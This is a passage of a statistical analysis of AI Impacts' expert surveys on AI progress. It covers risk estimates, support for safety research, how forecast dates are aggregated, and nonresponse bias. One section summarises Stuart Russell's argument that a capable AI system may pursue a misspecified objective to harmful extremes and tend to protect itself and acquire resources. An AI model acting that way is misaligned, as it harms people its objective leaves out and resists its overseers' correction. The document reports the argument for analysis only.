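Portfolio gives only a range for the last three in 2024. The 2024 shares for the two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals were 46% and 43%.

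None of the five ratings in the table clearly rose, and the small falls could be due to chance. The slight increase in the estimated probability of extinction therefore wasn't part of a general rise in worry about AI. A researcher can also give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

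In 2022, 59% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2023 the share was 55%. Many of them must have given a substantial probability of catastrophe in the same questionnaire. They may have had different concerns in mind, or thought that the public's worry was justified but based on the wrong reasons.

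### Support for safety research

The clearest change in the whole set of answers on risk is in how much researchers want society to prioritise AI safety research. The questionnaire defines this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving what they can do. It gives examples such as making machine learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. (In 2023 half the respondents saw an extra example about bias, which made no difference.)

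| Round | Answers | Want "more" or "much more" | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 167 | 49% | ±7.6 points |
| 2022 | 263 | 68% | ±5.6 points |
| 2023 | 1,329 | 70% | ±2.5 points |
| 2024 | – | 72% | – |

The margins of error are calculated from the sample sizes, as if the respondents were a random sample. The 19-point increase from 2016 to 2022 has a margin of about 9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2-point increase from 2022 to 2023 has a margin of about 6 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8. Portfolio doesn't report how many people answered this question in 2024, but even if all 1,580 respondents did, the last 2-point increase would still be within the margin of error.

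The whole increase in support for more safety research between 2016 and 2022 came from the share choosing "much more", which rose from 14% to 33%. The share choosing "more" stayed at 35%, while "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. The share who wanted less safety research also fell, from 13% to 11%, so the field did not split into two camps.

In 2022, AI Impacts also recontacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey, to compare the same people's answers over time. The figures here don't come from that comparison.

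The question asks whether safety research should get more or less priority than it has at the time, which makes the answers harder to compare across years. To use invented figures, suppose a researcher in 2016 thought that 5% of AI research should be about safety, when the actual figure was 1%. She would have answered "much more". If the actual figure had reached 5% by 2022, she would have answered "about the same" without having changed her mind. To the extent that safety research became a larger share of AI research between the rounds, the increase from 49% to 68% understates how much more of it researchers came to want. If that share also grew after 2022, the flat results since then understate the change in the same way.

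### Russell's problem

Another set of questions is about Stuart Russell's 2014 argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a very capable system will be good at choosing actions that achieve its objective, but that people find it very hard to write down an objective that covers everything they care about. He also argued that the system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

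Russell's central point is that a system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. As a result, he writes, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Suppose a company asks a system to plan deliveries as quickly and cheaply as possible. If the objective doesn't include drivers' rest, the plan that best meets it may leave them none.

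Respondents read Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk, then say whether it points at an important problem, how hard that problem is compared with others in AI, and how valuable it is to work on the problem today. Grace and colleagues report that all three ratings were higher in 2022 than in 2016.

| Rating of Russell's problem | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most important problems in the field | 21% | 13% |
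| Very important | 37% | 41% |
| Much harder than other problems in AI | 26% | 21% |
| Harder | 31% | 36% |

The share of respondents who chose one of the two highest ratings for importance was 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. For difficulty, it was 57% in both years. On both questions, some respondents seem to have moved from the strongest answer to the one below it. Answers to the long-run question also shifted away from extreme outcomes, so the two changes may have the same cause.

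Researchers were less convinced that anyone should work on the problem now. In 2022, 27% called it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, while 40% called it less valuable. The 2023 answers followed the same pattern. Someone who expects HLMI in several decades could reasonably think that an important and difficult problem can wait. If that were the reason, we would expect the answers to change when the expected date moved thirteen years closer, but they apparently didn't change much.

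### The preferred pace of progress

Since 2023 AI Impacts has also asked what speed of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. It asks them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes a common objection that slowing down would let less careful competitors take the lead.

| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
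|---|---|---|
| Faster | 39% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| of which "much slower" | 5% | 9% |

The 2024 shares, from Portfolio, add up to only 97%. The remaining 3% presumably chose "other", which Grace and colleagues left out of the 2023 figures. If it were left out of the 2024 figures too, "faster" and "slower" would each be at 35%.

Support for slowing down didn't grow between 2023 and 2024, but some of its supporters wanted a bigger slowdown. Only 9% chose "much slower", and the field was evenly divided between speeding up and slowing down. That may have changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. However, that survey asked a different question, and ESPAI respondents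 were choosing the pace that would make them most optimistic, which isn't quite the same as supporting a policy.

### When concern rose and when the dates fell

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, about four months after the 2022 survey closed. Support for more safety research rose by 23 points between 2016 and 2024, including 19 points before the launch. The forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier over the same period, but only one year of that shift came before the launch.

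The first of these comparisons is less reliable than it looks, because six years passed between the first two rounds and only fourteen months between the next two. Support grew by nineteen points in those six years, or about three points a year, and the 2023 result is compatible with continued growth at that rate or with no growth. The long-run question points more clearly to an early rise in concern, since its mean for "extremely bad" rose by five points before ChatGPT and fell by five in the year after it. At the very least, researchers' concern didn't jump in 2023 as their forecasts did.

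Respondents answer the long-run question assuming that HLMI will exist, so a researcher can bring her forecast forward and still think HLMI is as dangerous as before. Earlier HLMI would leave less time to make it safe, which is a reason for more concern, but she may think that most useful safety work can only start once the systems exist. Only the 100-year version of the extinction question has a deadline, and even there it hardly matters whether HLMI arrives after 24 years or 37.

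Concern and forecasts did move together in 2024, but the rise in concern was small and came two years after ChatGPT.

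## How individual answers become one date

AI Impacts calculates the headline date from hundreds of separate answers, so it can be a year that no respondent named. Several choices in the calculation can move the date even when nobody's beliefs change. Some of the thirteen-year fall, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, could therefore come from the calculation.

### Fitting a curve to each respondent

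Each respondent supplies three probabilities, each paired with a number of years. The invented respondent from the earlier example, here called Anna, gave 10% within 8 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 58.

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to the three pairs. The cumulative distribution function of a gamma distribution, which here gives the probability that HLMI has arrived within t years, is

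F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) · ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

The factor Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The parameters θ and k differ between respondents. The scale θ, measured in years, stretches the curve, so doubling it doubles every waiting time. The shape k determines how the curve begins. If k is 1, HLMI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, and the curve climbs from the start. If k is larger, the curve stays low at first and then rises more steeply. The average waiting time is k times θ.

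When k is 2, the formula simplifies to F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ) · e^(−t/θ). Anna's answers fit this curve with a θ of 15 years. At 25 years, t/θ is 1.67 and F(t) is 49.6%, close to the 50% she stated.

A curve with two parameters can pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but usually misses the third. AI Impacts' software picks the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. Tom Adamczewski's December 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts showed that this sometimes fits one point very poorly. One respondent put the chance at 90% after 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The squared difference is small, but the odds rose from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1. Roughly 15% of fits had problems of this kind. In the fixed-probabilities answers he examined, the poorly fitted point was always the 10% or the 90% point, so the 50% date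 was affected least.

AI Impacts could avoid these errors by reporting the raw answers, but then it couldn't combine the two halves of the sample, because one half gave years and the other gave probabilities. It also couldn't compare calendar years between rounds, since "in 20 years" means 2042 in one survey and 2043 in the next.

The FAOL date depends much more on the fitted curves than the HLMI date does. In the fixed-years half, the last HLMI question is about 40 years ahead. (It should have been 50, but AI Impacts kept a mistake from an earlier round for consistency.) The 2023 forecast of 24 years falls well within that range, so the curve only interpolates between answers. The last FAOL question is about 50 years ahead, but the forecast was 93 years, so the curve has to extend well past the answers. At 50 years the median answer was 10%, and at least 15% of respondents wrote 0%. If someone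 writes 0% for all three years, a gamma curve that rises only after 100 years fits her answers about as well as one that rises only after 10,000. Her contribution to the FAOL date then depends on which curve the software happens to return.

### Averaging the curves

Once every respondent has a curve, AI Impacts takes the average of all the curves at each year:

F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

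The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose Anna is one of three respondents. David expects HLMI soon and answers 3, 10 and 23 years. Ruth is very sceptical and answers 100, 300 and 700 years. Their answers also fit gamma curves with a k of 2. θ is 6 years for David and 180 years for Ruth.

| Years after the survey | David | Anna | Ruth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
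| 10 | 50% | 14% | 0% | 21% |
| 20 | 85% | 38% | 1% | 41% |
| 28 | 95% | 56% | 1% | 50% |
| 50 | 100% | 85% | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% after 27.5 years. The median of the three individual horizons is Anna's 25 years, and their mean is 112 years. Averaging the curves limits Ruth's influence because she can't contribute a probability below zero, however far away she thinks HLMI is.

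If Ruth brings her 50% date forward from 300 years to 100, the group's date moves only two years earlier. If Anna instead goes from 25 years to 15, the group's date moves seven and a half years earlier. The headline date depends mostly on people whose own dates are fairly close to it, so a few sceptics changing their minds couldn't have produced a thirteen-year fall.

The method makes a much bigger difference at the two ends of the curve. The average of the three probabilities reaches 10% after 6 years, because David's is already 26% by then, but it doesn't reach 90% until year 439, because Ruth's rises so slowly. If AI Impacts took the median of the three probabilities at each year instead, the result would be Anna's curve, which reaches 10% after 8 years and 90% after 58.

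Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real answers. For HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations, the median curve starts below the average and later rises above it. The two methods differ most where respondents disagree most. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, he found one large group of respondents with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. Hardly any of them gave a probability close to the average of around 50%, and the median could jump from one group's answers to the other's if a few people changed their minds.

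### "Never" and discarded answers

Some respondents in the fixed-probabilities half write "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years. In 2022, AI Impacts replaced these answers with the highest number anyone else had given. In 2023, it replaced them with 100,000,000 years. The method therefore differed between the two rounds, whose aggregate dates are thirteen years apart.

It can only have worked against the fall, unless someone in 2022 wrote a number above 100 million. A larger replacement makes the 2023 date later, if it changes it at all, and so makes the fall look smaller. The effect must be tiny, though. If Ruth answered "never" to all three questions, the date for the three invented respondents would move from 27.5 years to 27.9. (The mean of their individual horizons would go from 112 years to about 33 million.)

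Very few people answered "never". In the 2023 data that Adamczewski tabulates, the mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years. With 875 people in that half of the sample, each "never" adds about 114,000 years to the mean, so probably four people gave that answer. The mean for a 50% chance is 1,310 years, which is too low for even one "never". The same calculation gives about three for a 50% chance of FAOL. Such small counts would explain why Grace and colleagues found that the number they chose to represent "never" made little difference to their results.

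In the fixed-years half, someone who thinks HLMI will never arrive writes 0% three times, and AI Impacts doesn't need to replace anything. If a tenth of respondents do this, the others must average 56% before the whole group averages 50%, and if more than half do, the group average can never reach 50%.

AI Impacts also discards answers that contradict themselves, such as a 40% chance of HLMI within 10 years but a 20% chance within 20. Some respondents seem to have thought they should divide 100% among the three years, so AI Impacts drops answers that add up to 100% if the same person gave falling probabilities elsewhere. It also removes incomplete answers and most answers without a usable number. When someone writes "2033" where the question asks for a number of years, AI Impacts changes it to 10, because the software would otherwise place HLMI 2,033 years away.

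AI Impacts applied the same rules in both years but removed a larger share of answers in 2023 (about 1,360 of 17,793, or 7.6%) than in 2022 (about 220 of 5,218, or 4.2%), based on Grace and colleagues' counts for all milestones together. If the discarded answers came mostly from sceptics, the removals would make the 2023 date too early and exaggerate the fall from 2022.

A worst case gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose every discarded answer came from someone who would have ruled HLMI out, and that the shares of answers discarded were the same for HLMI as for all milestones. If those people were put back in the 2023 sample, everyone else's average would have to reach 54% for the overall average to reach 50%. The average curve rises by roughly one percentage point a year at that distance (in the fixed-years half, the mean answer was 35% for 20 years and 55% for 40), so the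 2023 date would be about four years later. By the same reasoning, the 2022 date would be at least two years later. The date would still fall by about eleven years between the two surveys. The assumption about discarded answers is surely too pessimistic, since people who misread the question presumably include some who expect HLMI soon.

### The reanalysis of December 2024

Adamczewski tested most of these choices on the 2023 answers. He wrote new software because the earlier analysis relied on notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Ben Weinstein-Raun announced the results on 16 December in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a short post with no calculations of its own.

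Adamczewski first changed how the software fits each curve. He replaced the squared differences with log loss, which heavily penalises a curve that gives 99.98% where the respondent answered 90%. He also tried other families of curves, including the Weibull distribution and a flexible type of his own that always passes through all three of a respondent's points. Many individual curves improved, but the average of all respondents barely changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

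He then compared ways of combining the curves, including the geometric mean of odds, a well-known alternative to the ordinary average that gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average only falls to about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. But the geometric mean doesn't give a usable result if anyone answers exactly 0% or 100%, as many respondents do. Adamczewski got it to work by capping the extreme answers, and found that the ordinary average gives about the same result as a geometric mean that treats everything below roughly 10% as 10% and everything above roughly 90% as 90%. The published curves therefore depend little on how sure the most confident respondents are.

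He chose the median, though he rated his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considered the two questions to be different ways of asking the same thing. Researchers who cite the survey mostly give the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Of seven papers he found that mentioned either forecast, six gave only that one.

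| 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 80% date for FAOL is more than seven centuries after the 50% date because the average probability can't reach 80% until the sceptics' probabilities have risen enough. The average for the three invented respondents takes 439 years to reach 90% for the same reason.

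The 2073 in the last row is 26 years later than the published 2047, but most of that difference comes from adding the FAOL answers. When Adamczewski kept the two questions apart, he got 50% dates "very similar" to the published ones. The raw answers suggest that using medians makes the HLMI date slightly later. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answer was 20 years, compared with 17 from the averaged curves. In the fixed-years half, the median respondent reached 50% after 40 years, compared with 34. Comparing a 2023 date based on medians with the 2022 date based on averages would therefore understate how much earlier the date became, and comparing 2073 with 2060 would make it seem to have become later.

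Respondents also disagree far more than a single date suggests. In the pooled answers, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048. The band around the average curve in the paper by Grace and colleagues is much narrower because it shows only how precisely the survey measures the average. It shrank between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew, not because researchers had come to agree.

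### Small differences between published figures

Adamczewski's table gives 2110 for FAOL under the original method, whereas Grace and colleagues give 2116. He doesn't explain the difference. It may arise partly because many respondents' curves depend on guesswork beyond 50 years, and two programs could easily fit different curves to their answers. Both programs give 2047 for HLMI, where this problem hardly arises.

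The six-year difference could matter for the 2024 round, because AI Impacts planned to use the new software for later surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the 2024 date for FAOL as 2098. If that figure comes from the new software, it should be compared with 2110, and the fall since 2023 was 12 years instead of 18. The five-year fall for HLMI wouldn't be affected if AI Impacts kept averaging the curves. If it switched to medians, the true fall was probably a little larger than five years.

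AI Impacts had already changed the 2022 survey's HLMI date from 2059 to 2060 by January 2024, when it last updated its page on the 2023 survey. Neither that page nor the journal paper explains the change. The date may depend on when in 2022 the counting starts, which would also account for the paper's 37-year horizon. The survey ran in the middle of the year, and 37.4 years from the beginning of July 2022 is 2059.9, which rounds to 2060, while 2022 plus 37 is 2059. The fall to 2047 is therefore twelve or thirteen years, depending on which date is used for the 2022 survey.

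The paper doesn't explain why it gives two dates for FAOL in 2016 either. The 2022 date is 28 years later than one of them, 2136, and 26 years later than the other, 2138. Both discrepancies are small compared with the changes between rounds, except for the change in HLMI from 2016 to 2022, which is one year, or two with the older figure.

### Testing for chance

Grace and colleagues ran Yuen's test only on the fixed-probabilities half of the sample, presumably because those respondents stated their 50% horizon directly, so the comparison needed no fitted curves.

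Comparing ordinary means would be useless here. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL in 2023 was about 784,000 years, almost entirely because a few people's answers of "never" were converted to 100,000,000 years. Yuen's test avoids this by trimming a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each group, commonly 20% at each end. It then divides the difference between the remaining means by a standard error that allows for the trimming. Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing answers to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

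| 50% forecast | Fall in the trimmed mean horizon | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 12.5 years | 7.6 to 17.4 years | .0001 |
| FAOL | 37.5 years | 13.1 to 62.0 years | .0052 |

The p-value for HLMI is .0001 in the paper's text but 0 in its table, and either value makes chance a very poor explanation for the difference. All the p-values in the table are multiples of .0002, which suggests that the test used 5,000 samples. A zero would then mean that none of them produced a difference as large as the real one, so the true p-value is probably below about .0002.

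The FAOL date also clearly fell, but the size of the fall is much less certain. The true difference in that half of the sample could plausibly be 15 years or 60 years.

These are differences in horizons, and about 1.2 years of each comes from the fourteen months between the surveys. The HLMI date in this half therefore moved about 11 years earlier, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 16. That is close to the thirteen years from the headline figures, although this calculation doesn't use gamma curves or average probabilities, and the treatment of "never" doesn't affect it. This similarity is the best available evidence that the fall doesn't depend on the method. Adamczewski's reanalysis covers only 2023, so it can't establish this by itself, but it shows that the 2023 date doesn't depend on the particular curve AI Impacts chose.

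The later fall, from 2047 to 2042, is probably not due to chance either. If the 2024 answers were about as spread out as the earlier ones and the same share of respondents saw the HLMI question, the standard error of the difference in the fixed-probabilities half would be about two years. The horizon for the whole sample shrank by six years. If it shrank by as much in this half, the change would be about three standard errors.

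The test result for HLMI leaves little doubt that the 2022 and 2023 respondents came from groups with different views. But the p-value would be just as small if no researcher had changed their mind and the 2023 survey had reached, or attracted replies from, a different kind of researcher.

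## Changes in who answered

AI research grew very fast between the ESPAI rounds, so some changes in the answers could come from new respondents rather than from people changing their minds. The measurable part of this effect is small for the forecast date, which moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The effect could be much larger for the answers on catastrophic risk, because so many people abandoned the 2022 questionnaire.

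### A much larger field

The number of authors at NeurIPS and ICML grew about fivefold between AI Impacts' first two rounds. AI Impacts invited some 1,600 to 1,700 of them in 2016. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report inviting 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences. For its 2022 round, AI Impacts split the 2021 authors at random with another survey team. It contacted about 4,271 people from its half, so the whole list would have had about 8,500. Even if everyone on the 2016 list had published at the two conferences in 2021, they would have made up only about a fifth of the authors.

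Newcomers change the average only if their answers differ from those of more experienced researchers. Grace and colleagues found no significant relation in 2023 between a respondent's HLMI forecast and either their time in the field or their number of citations. But each group they compared had only about 50 people, so they could easily have missed a ten-year difference. Even a difference that large wouldn't explain much of the fall. If newcomers expected HLMI ten years sooner than everyone else, and their share of the sample rose by ten percentage points in fourteen months, the average forecast would move about one year earlier.

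Newcomers seem slightly more worried. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those with five or more years in their field and 48% of those with twenty or more. If about half the respondents had less than five years in their field, the figure for that half would be around 61%. A 20-point rise in newcomers' share of respondents would then add only about a point and a half to the overall figure.

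### The four added venues

AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, to six in 2023, the same year the forecast date fell the most. For every milestone also included in the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues checked whether researchers who had published at the original two conferences answered differently from the rest of the 2023 sample. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 (58%) had published at one or both of those conferences.

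The 50% date for HLMI differed by a quarter of a year. For 35 of the 38 milestones, the difference was less than seven months. The exceptions were telephone banking (1.3 years), beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and FAOL (6.3 years).

Grace and colleagues don't say which group gave the earlier dates. It is also unclear whether they compared the original venues with the added ones, as their table's title indicates, or with the whole sample, as their main text indicates. Either way, limiting the 2023 sample to the original venues would change the thirteen-year fall for HLMI by no more than three months and the 48-year fall for FAOL by no more than about six years.

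The paper gives no margins of error for these differences. Judging by how much the HLMI answers vary, the standard error is probably between one and a half and two years, so respondents from the added venues might expect HLMI about three years earlier or later than the other respondents. Because the added venues account for 42% of the sample, a three-year difference would move the combined date by a little over a year.

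The expansion therefore explains almost none of the fall in the HLMI date. It can't explain any of the fall between 2023 and 2024, because AI Impacts used six venues in both rounds. But the people who publish at NeurIPS and ICML could have changed between 2021 and 2022, which this comparison wouldn't show.

### Separating opinion from composition

If we group respondents, for example by the region where they took their first degree, we can split a change in the average probability exactly into two parts. One part comes from changes in the answers within each group, and the other, the composition effect, comes from changes in each group's share of the sample.

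Let A(y) be the average probability that HLMI arrives by year y. If a group has share s of the sample and an average probability F(y), then A(y) is the sum of s · F(y) over all groups. With 1 for the earlier round and 2 for the later one, the change is

A₂(y) − A₁(y) = Σ ½(s₁ + s₂) · [F₂(y) − F₁(y)] + Σ ½[F₁(y) + F₂(y)] · (s₂ − s₁)

The first sum is the change in opinion within groups, and the second is the composition effect. Nothing is left over.

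In an invented example, an optimistic group raises its estimate of the chance of HLMI by 2050 from 60% to 70% between two survey rounds, and a sceptical group raises its estimate from 20% to 30%. The optimists also grow from 25% of the sample to 40%, and the average estimate rises from 30% to 46%. Both groups moved by ten points, so changes of opinion account for ten of the sixteen points. The other six come from the optimists' larger share of the sample, because that share grew by 15 percentage points and their estimate was 40 points higher than the sceptics' in both rounds.

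The largest known difference between groups is regional. In the 2016 round, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia put HLMI about 30 years away, while those with degrees from North America put it about 74 years away (Grace et al., 2018). This 44-year gap gives a rough idea of how much the mix of respondents would have to change to produce a thirteen-year fall.

The survey averages probabilities rather than years, so differences in years add up only roughly. If it averaged years, a thirteen-year drop would require the Asian group's share to rise by 30 percentage points at the expense of the North American group, since 13 is 30% of the 44-year gap between them. If probabilities are averaged and each group's answers follow a gamma curve with a k of 2, a sample split evenly between the groups would put HLMI about 46 years away. To bring that down by thirteen years, the Asian group would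 have to grow from 50% to 88% of the sample, a rise of 38 points.

The real share changed far less than that. Of the 1,609 people in the 2023 regional comparison, 624 (39%) had taken their first degree in Asia. The share among the 2016 respondents was about a quarter, judging by the percentages Zhang and colleagues give for those who did and didn't reply when contacted again. A 30-point rise to 39% would mean the share was only 9% in 2022, well below its 2016 level.

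Regional composition might matter more over the period from 2016 to 2023. The Asian group's share grew by about 14 points. If the 44-year gap had persisted and all of that growth had come at the expense of the North American group, the change would account for about six of the fourteen years by which the forecast date moved. But Grace and colleagues found that by 2023 the Asian group expected HLMI only 11 years sooner than everyone else combined. With that smaller gap, the change in composition would account for a year and a half.

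This method works only for groups that somebody has measured, and researchers might also differ in ways that no questionnaire covers, such as how impressed they are by language models. For dates this far ahead, the average probability of HLMI rises by about one percentage point with each later year, so the 2022 respondents must have given HLMI by 2047 a probability of about 37%, compared with 50% in 2023. If nobody changed their mind, a 13-point rise would require replacing more than a fifth of the sample, swapping people who say 20% for people who say 80%. This is possible, because in each survey more than four fifths of the invited authors didn't answer, but the mix of authors willing to reply would have to change very sharply within fourteen months.

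### Researchers who don't answer

Nonresponse bias depends on how many people fail to answer and how different their opinions are. If r is the response rate, the survey's average differs from that of all invited researchers by

bias = (1 − r) · (average of respondents − average of nonrespondents)

If the bias stays the same from round to round, it shifts every round's results by the same amount, so the measured changes between rounds are still correct. If it grows or shrinks, those changes are wrong too.

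The response rate fell by about half between 2016 and 2024, but this makes little difference by itself because the great majority of those surveyed already didn't respond in 2016. If respondents had always expected HLMI ten years sooner than nonrespondents, and the dates are treated as simple averages, the survey's date would have been 7.9 years too early in 2016 and 9.0 years too early in 2024. The falling response rate would then account for only about one of the 19 years by which the date moved.

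Nonresponse could explain the shift to earlier HLMI forecasts between 2022 and 2023 only if the difference in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents had changed. If the two groups had agreed in 2022, respondents would have had to expect HLMI about 15 years sooner than nonrespondents by October 2023.

(The 15% response rate for 2023 counts only email addresses that worked. AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 addresses, of which 1,607 failed, leaving 18,459. This, and not rounding, is why 2,778 replies to roughly 20,000 invitations come to 15%. If the 2024 count of 19,874 includes failed addresses at a similar rate, the comparable figure for that year is 11%.)

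The survey can't show what nonrespondents think, but their careers are largely public. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up the backgrounds of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, both chosen at random. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among nonrespondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invited researchers overall, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

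These differences probably didn't change the survey's HLMI date much. About 15% of respondents work in industry, compared with a quarter of nonrespondents. Even if industry researchers expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics, their low response rate would make the survey's date less than a year too late. The shortage of respondents from Asia would also make the date slightly too late, since Asian graduates tend to expect HLMI sooner. Women generally gave less extreme probabilities for both very good and very bad outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the field.

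The imbalance also seems to have existed for some time. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with nonrespondents in their 2019 survey and found that, as in 2023, respondents were less influential by citation measures and more likely to work in academia. Two surveys four years apart can't rule out a change in 2022, but the similar results are consistent with a fairly constant bias.

Such comparisons miss researchers at the leading AI companies who no longer publish at these venues. They aren't on the invitation list, so they don't count as nonrespondents. Their companies have commercial reasons to keep results private, and more of these researchers may have dropped off the list in each round, though the number isn't known. In interviews in 2025, Field and colleagues found researchers at these companies less sceptical of explosive growth than academics. If the company researchers also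 expect HLMI sooner, their growing absence would have made the later surveys' dates too late, and the real shift towards earlier dates would have been larger than reported.

Payment can also change who responds. AI Impacts has tried different payments over the years. At the start of the 2023 round, it offered half of a pilot group of 2,006 people $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and offered the other half nothing. The paid half responded substantially more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment should attract people who aren't interested enough in the topic to spend 15 minutes on the survey for free. If enthusiasts expect HLMI sooner than their colleagues do, higher payment would make the forecast date later.

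### Whether worried researchers answer more often

A common objection to the survey's results on risk is that people who worry about AI are more eager to answer. Markus Anderljung, who had worked on the 2019 survey, raised a version of this when the 2022 results came out. The survey had prominently shown the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he asked whether that had influenced who took part. Stein-Perlman (2022) replied, in the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, that AI Impacts had no data on this and that he couldn't think of a good way to measure it.

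Grace reports in the FAQ that AI Impacts has since found similar response rates for invitations with different logos and affiliations. The 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the questionnaire didn't mention human extinction until its third page. About 15% of the people who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, many of them probably before that page. Some recipients may have recognised the authors or followed the links to earlier surveys.

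Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Nearly all professional AI safety researchers would choose that answer, so they make up at most about a tenth of the sample. More importantly, respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little still gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment. These people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI.

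This last result is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence that activists think like the other respondents, since two groups with the same median can still have quite different answers.

Some researchers may also refuse to answer because they disapprove of the whole discussion. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10% of nonrespondents don't answer because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. If all of that 10% would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and the other nonrespondents think like respondents, the share of invited researchers giving it at least 5% would be 53% instead of 58%. The median would still be 5%.

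Selection could also have affected the forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers might well expect HLMI sooner. But in 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so few had a special interest in the question.

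All of this evidence is about the 2023 sample, but selection distorts a trend only if it changed between surveys. It may have changed in 2023, when the New York Times, Vox and the Economist cited the results of the 2022 survey. Authors invited that October were therefore more likely to know what the survey was about. If this led more worried people to respond, it should have raised the answers on risk. Instead, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. This kind of selection can't explain the fall, but the fall might have been larger without it.

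### People who stopped partway

The share of respondents who finished the questionnaire rose from 73% (536 of 738) in 2022 to 95% (2,650 of 2,778) in 2023. The question about the long-run impact of HLMI got 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, so its results leave out 24% of respondents in 2022 and 3% in 2023.

Grace and colleagues say that all participants received this question, though they may mean only the 2023 round. It seems to have gone to everyone in 2022 too. That year, 179 answers were missing and 202 people didn't finish the survey, which fits if most of those people stopped before reaching the question.

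In the published figures, the share of people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The next table shows what the shares would be among everyone who started the survey, under different assumptions about those who didn't answer this question.

| Assumption about missing respondents | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them, as the published figures do | 48% | 38% |
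| All would have answered below 10% | 36% | 37% |
| All would have answered 10% or more | 61% | 40% |
| 38% would have answered 10% or more | 46% | 38% |

The fall disappears under the extreme assumption that everyone missing in both years was unconcerned. For the 2022 share to drop to 38%, no more than about 12 of the 179 missing people could have given 10% or more. If the 179 had answered like the 2023 sample, the share would still have fallen by eight points.

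The missing people may have been less concerned than the rest, since sceptics may lose patience with a long questionnaire about machines that can do every task. But if questions about disaster had driven many sceptics away in 2022, they would probably have done so again in 2023, when almost everyone finished the survey. Concern most likely did fall between the two rounds, by somewhat less than ten points.

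The 2022 dropouts also make it less certain when support for safety research rose, though not that it rose, because almost nobody dropped out in 2023. In 2023, 48% of respondents answered the question about safety research, compared with 36% in 2022. If AI Impacts assigned it to the same share of people in both years, about 90 answers are missing from 2022. If none of the people who didn't give them had wanted more safety research, the share wanting more in 2022 would be 51% instead of 68%, barely above the 49% of 2016, and nearly all of the rise would have come in 2023, after ChatGPT. If half of them had wanted more, the 2022 share would be 63%, and most of the rise would still have come by 2022.

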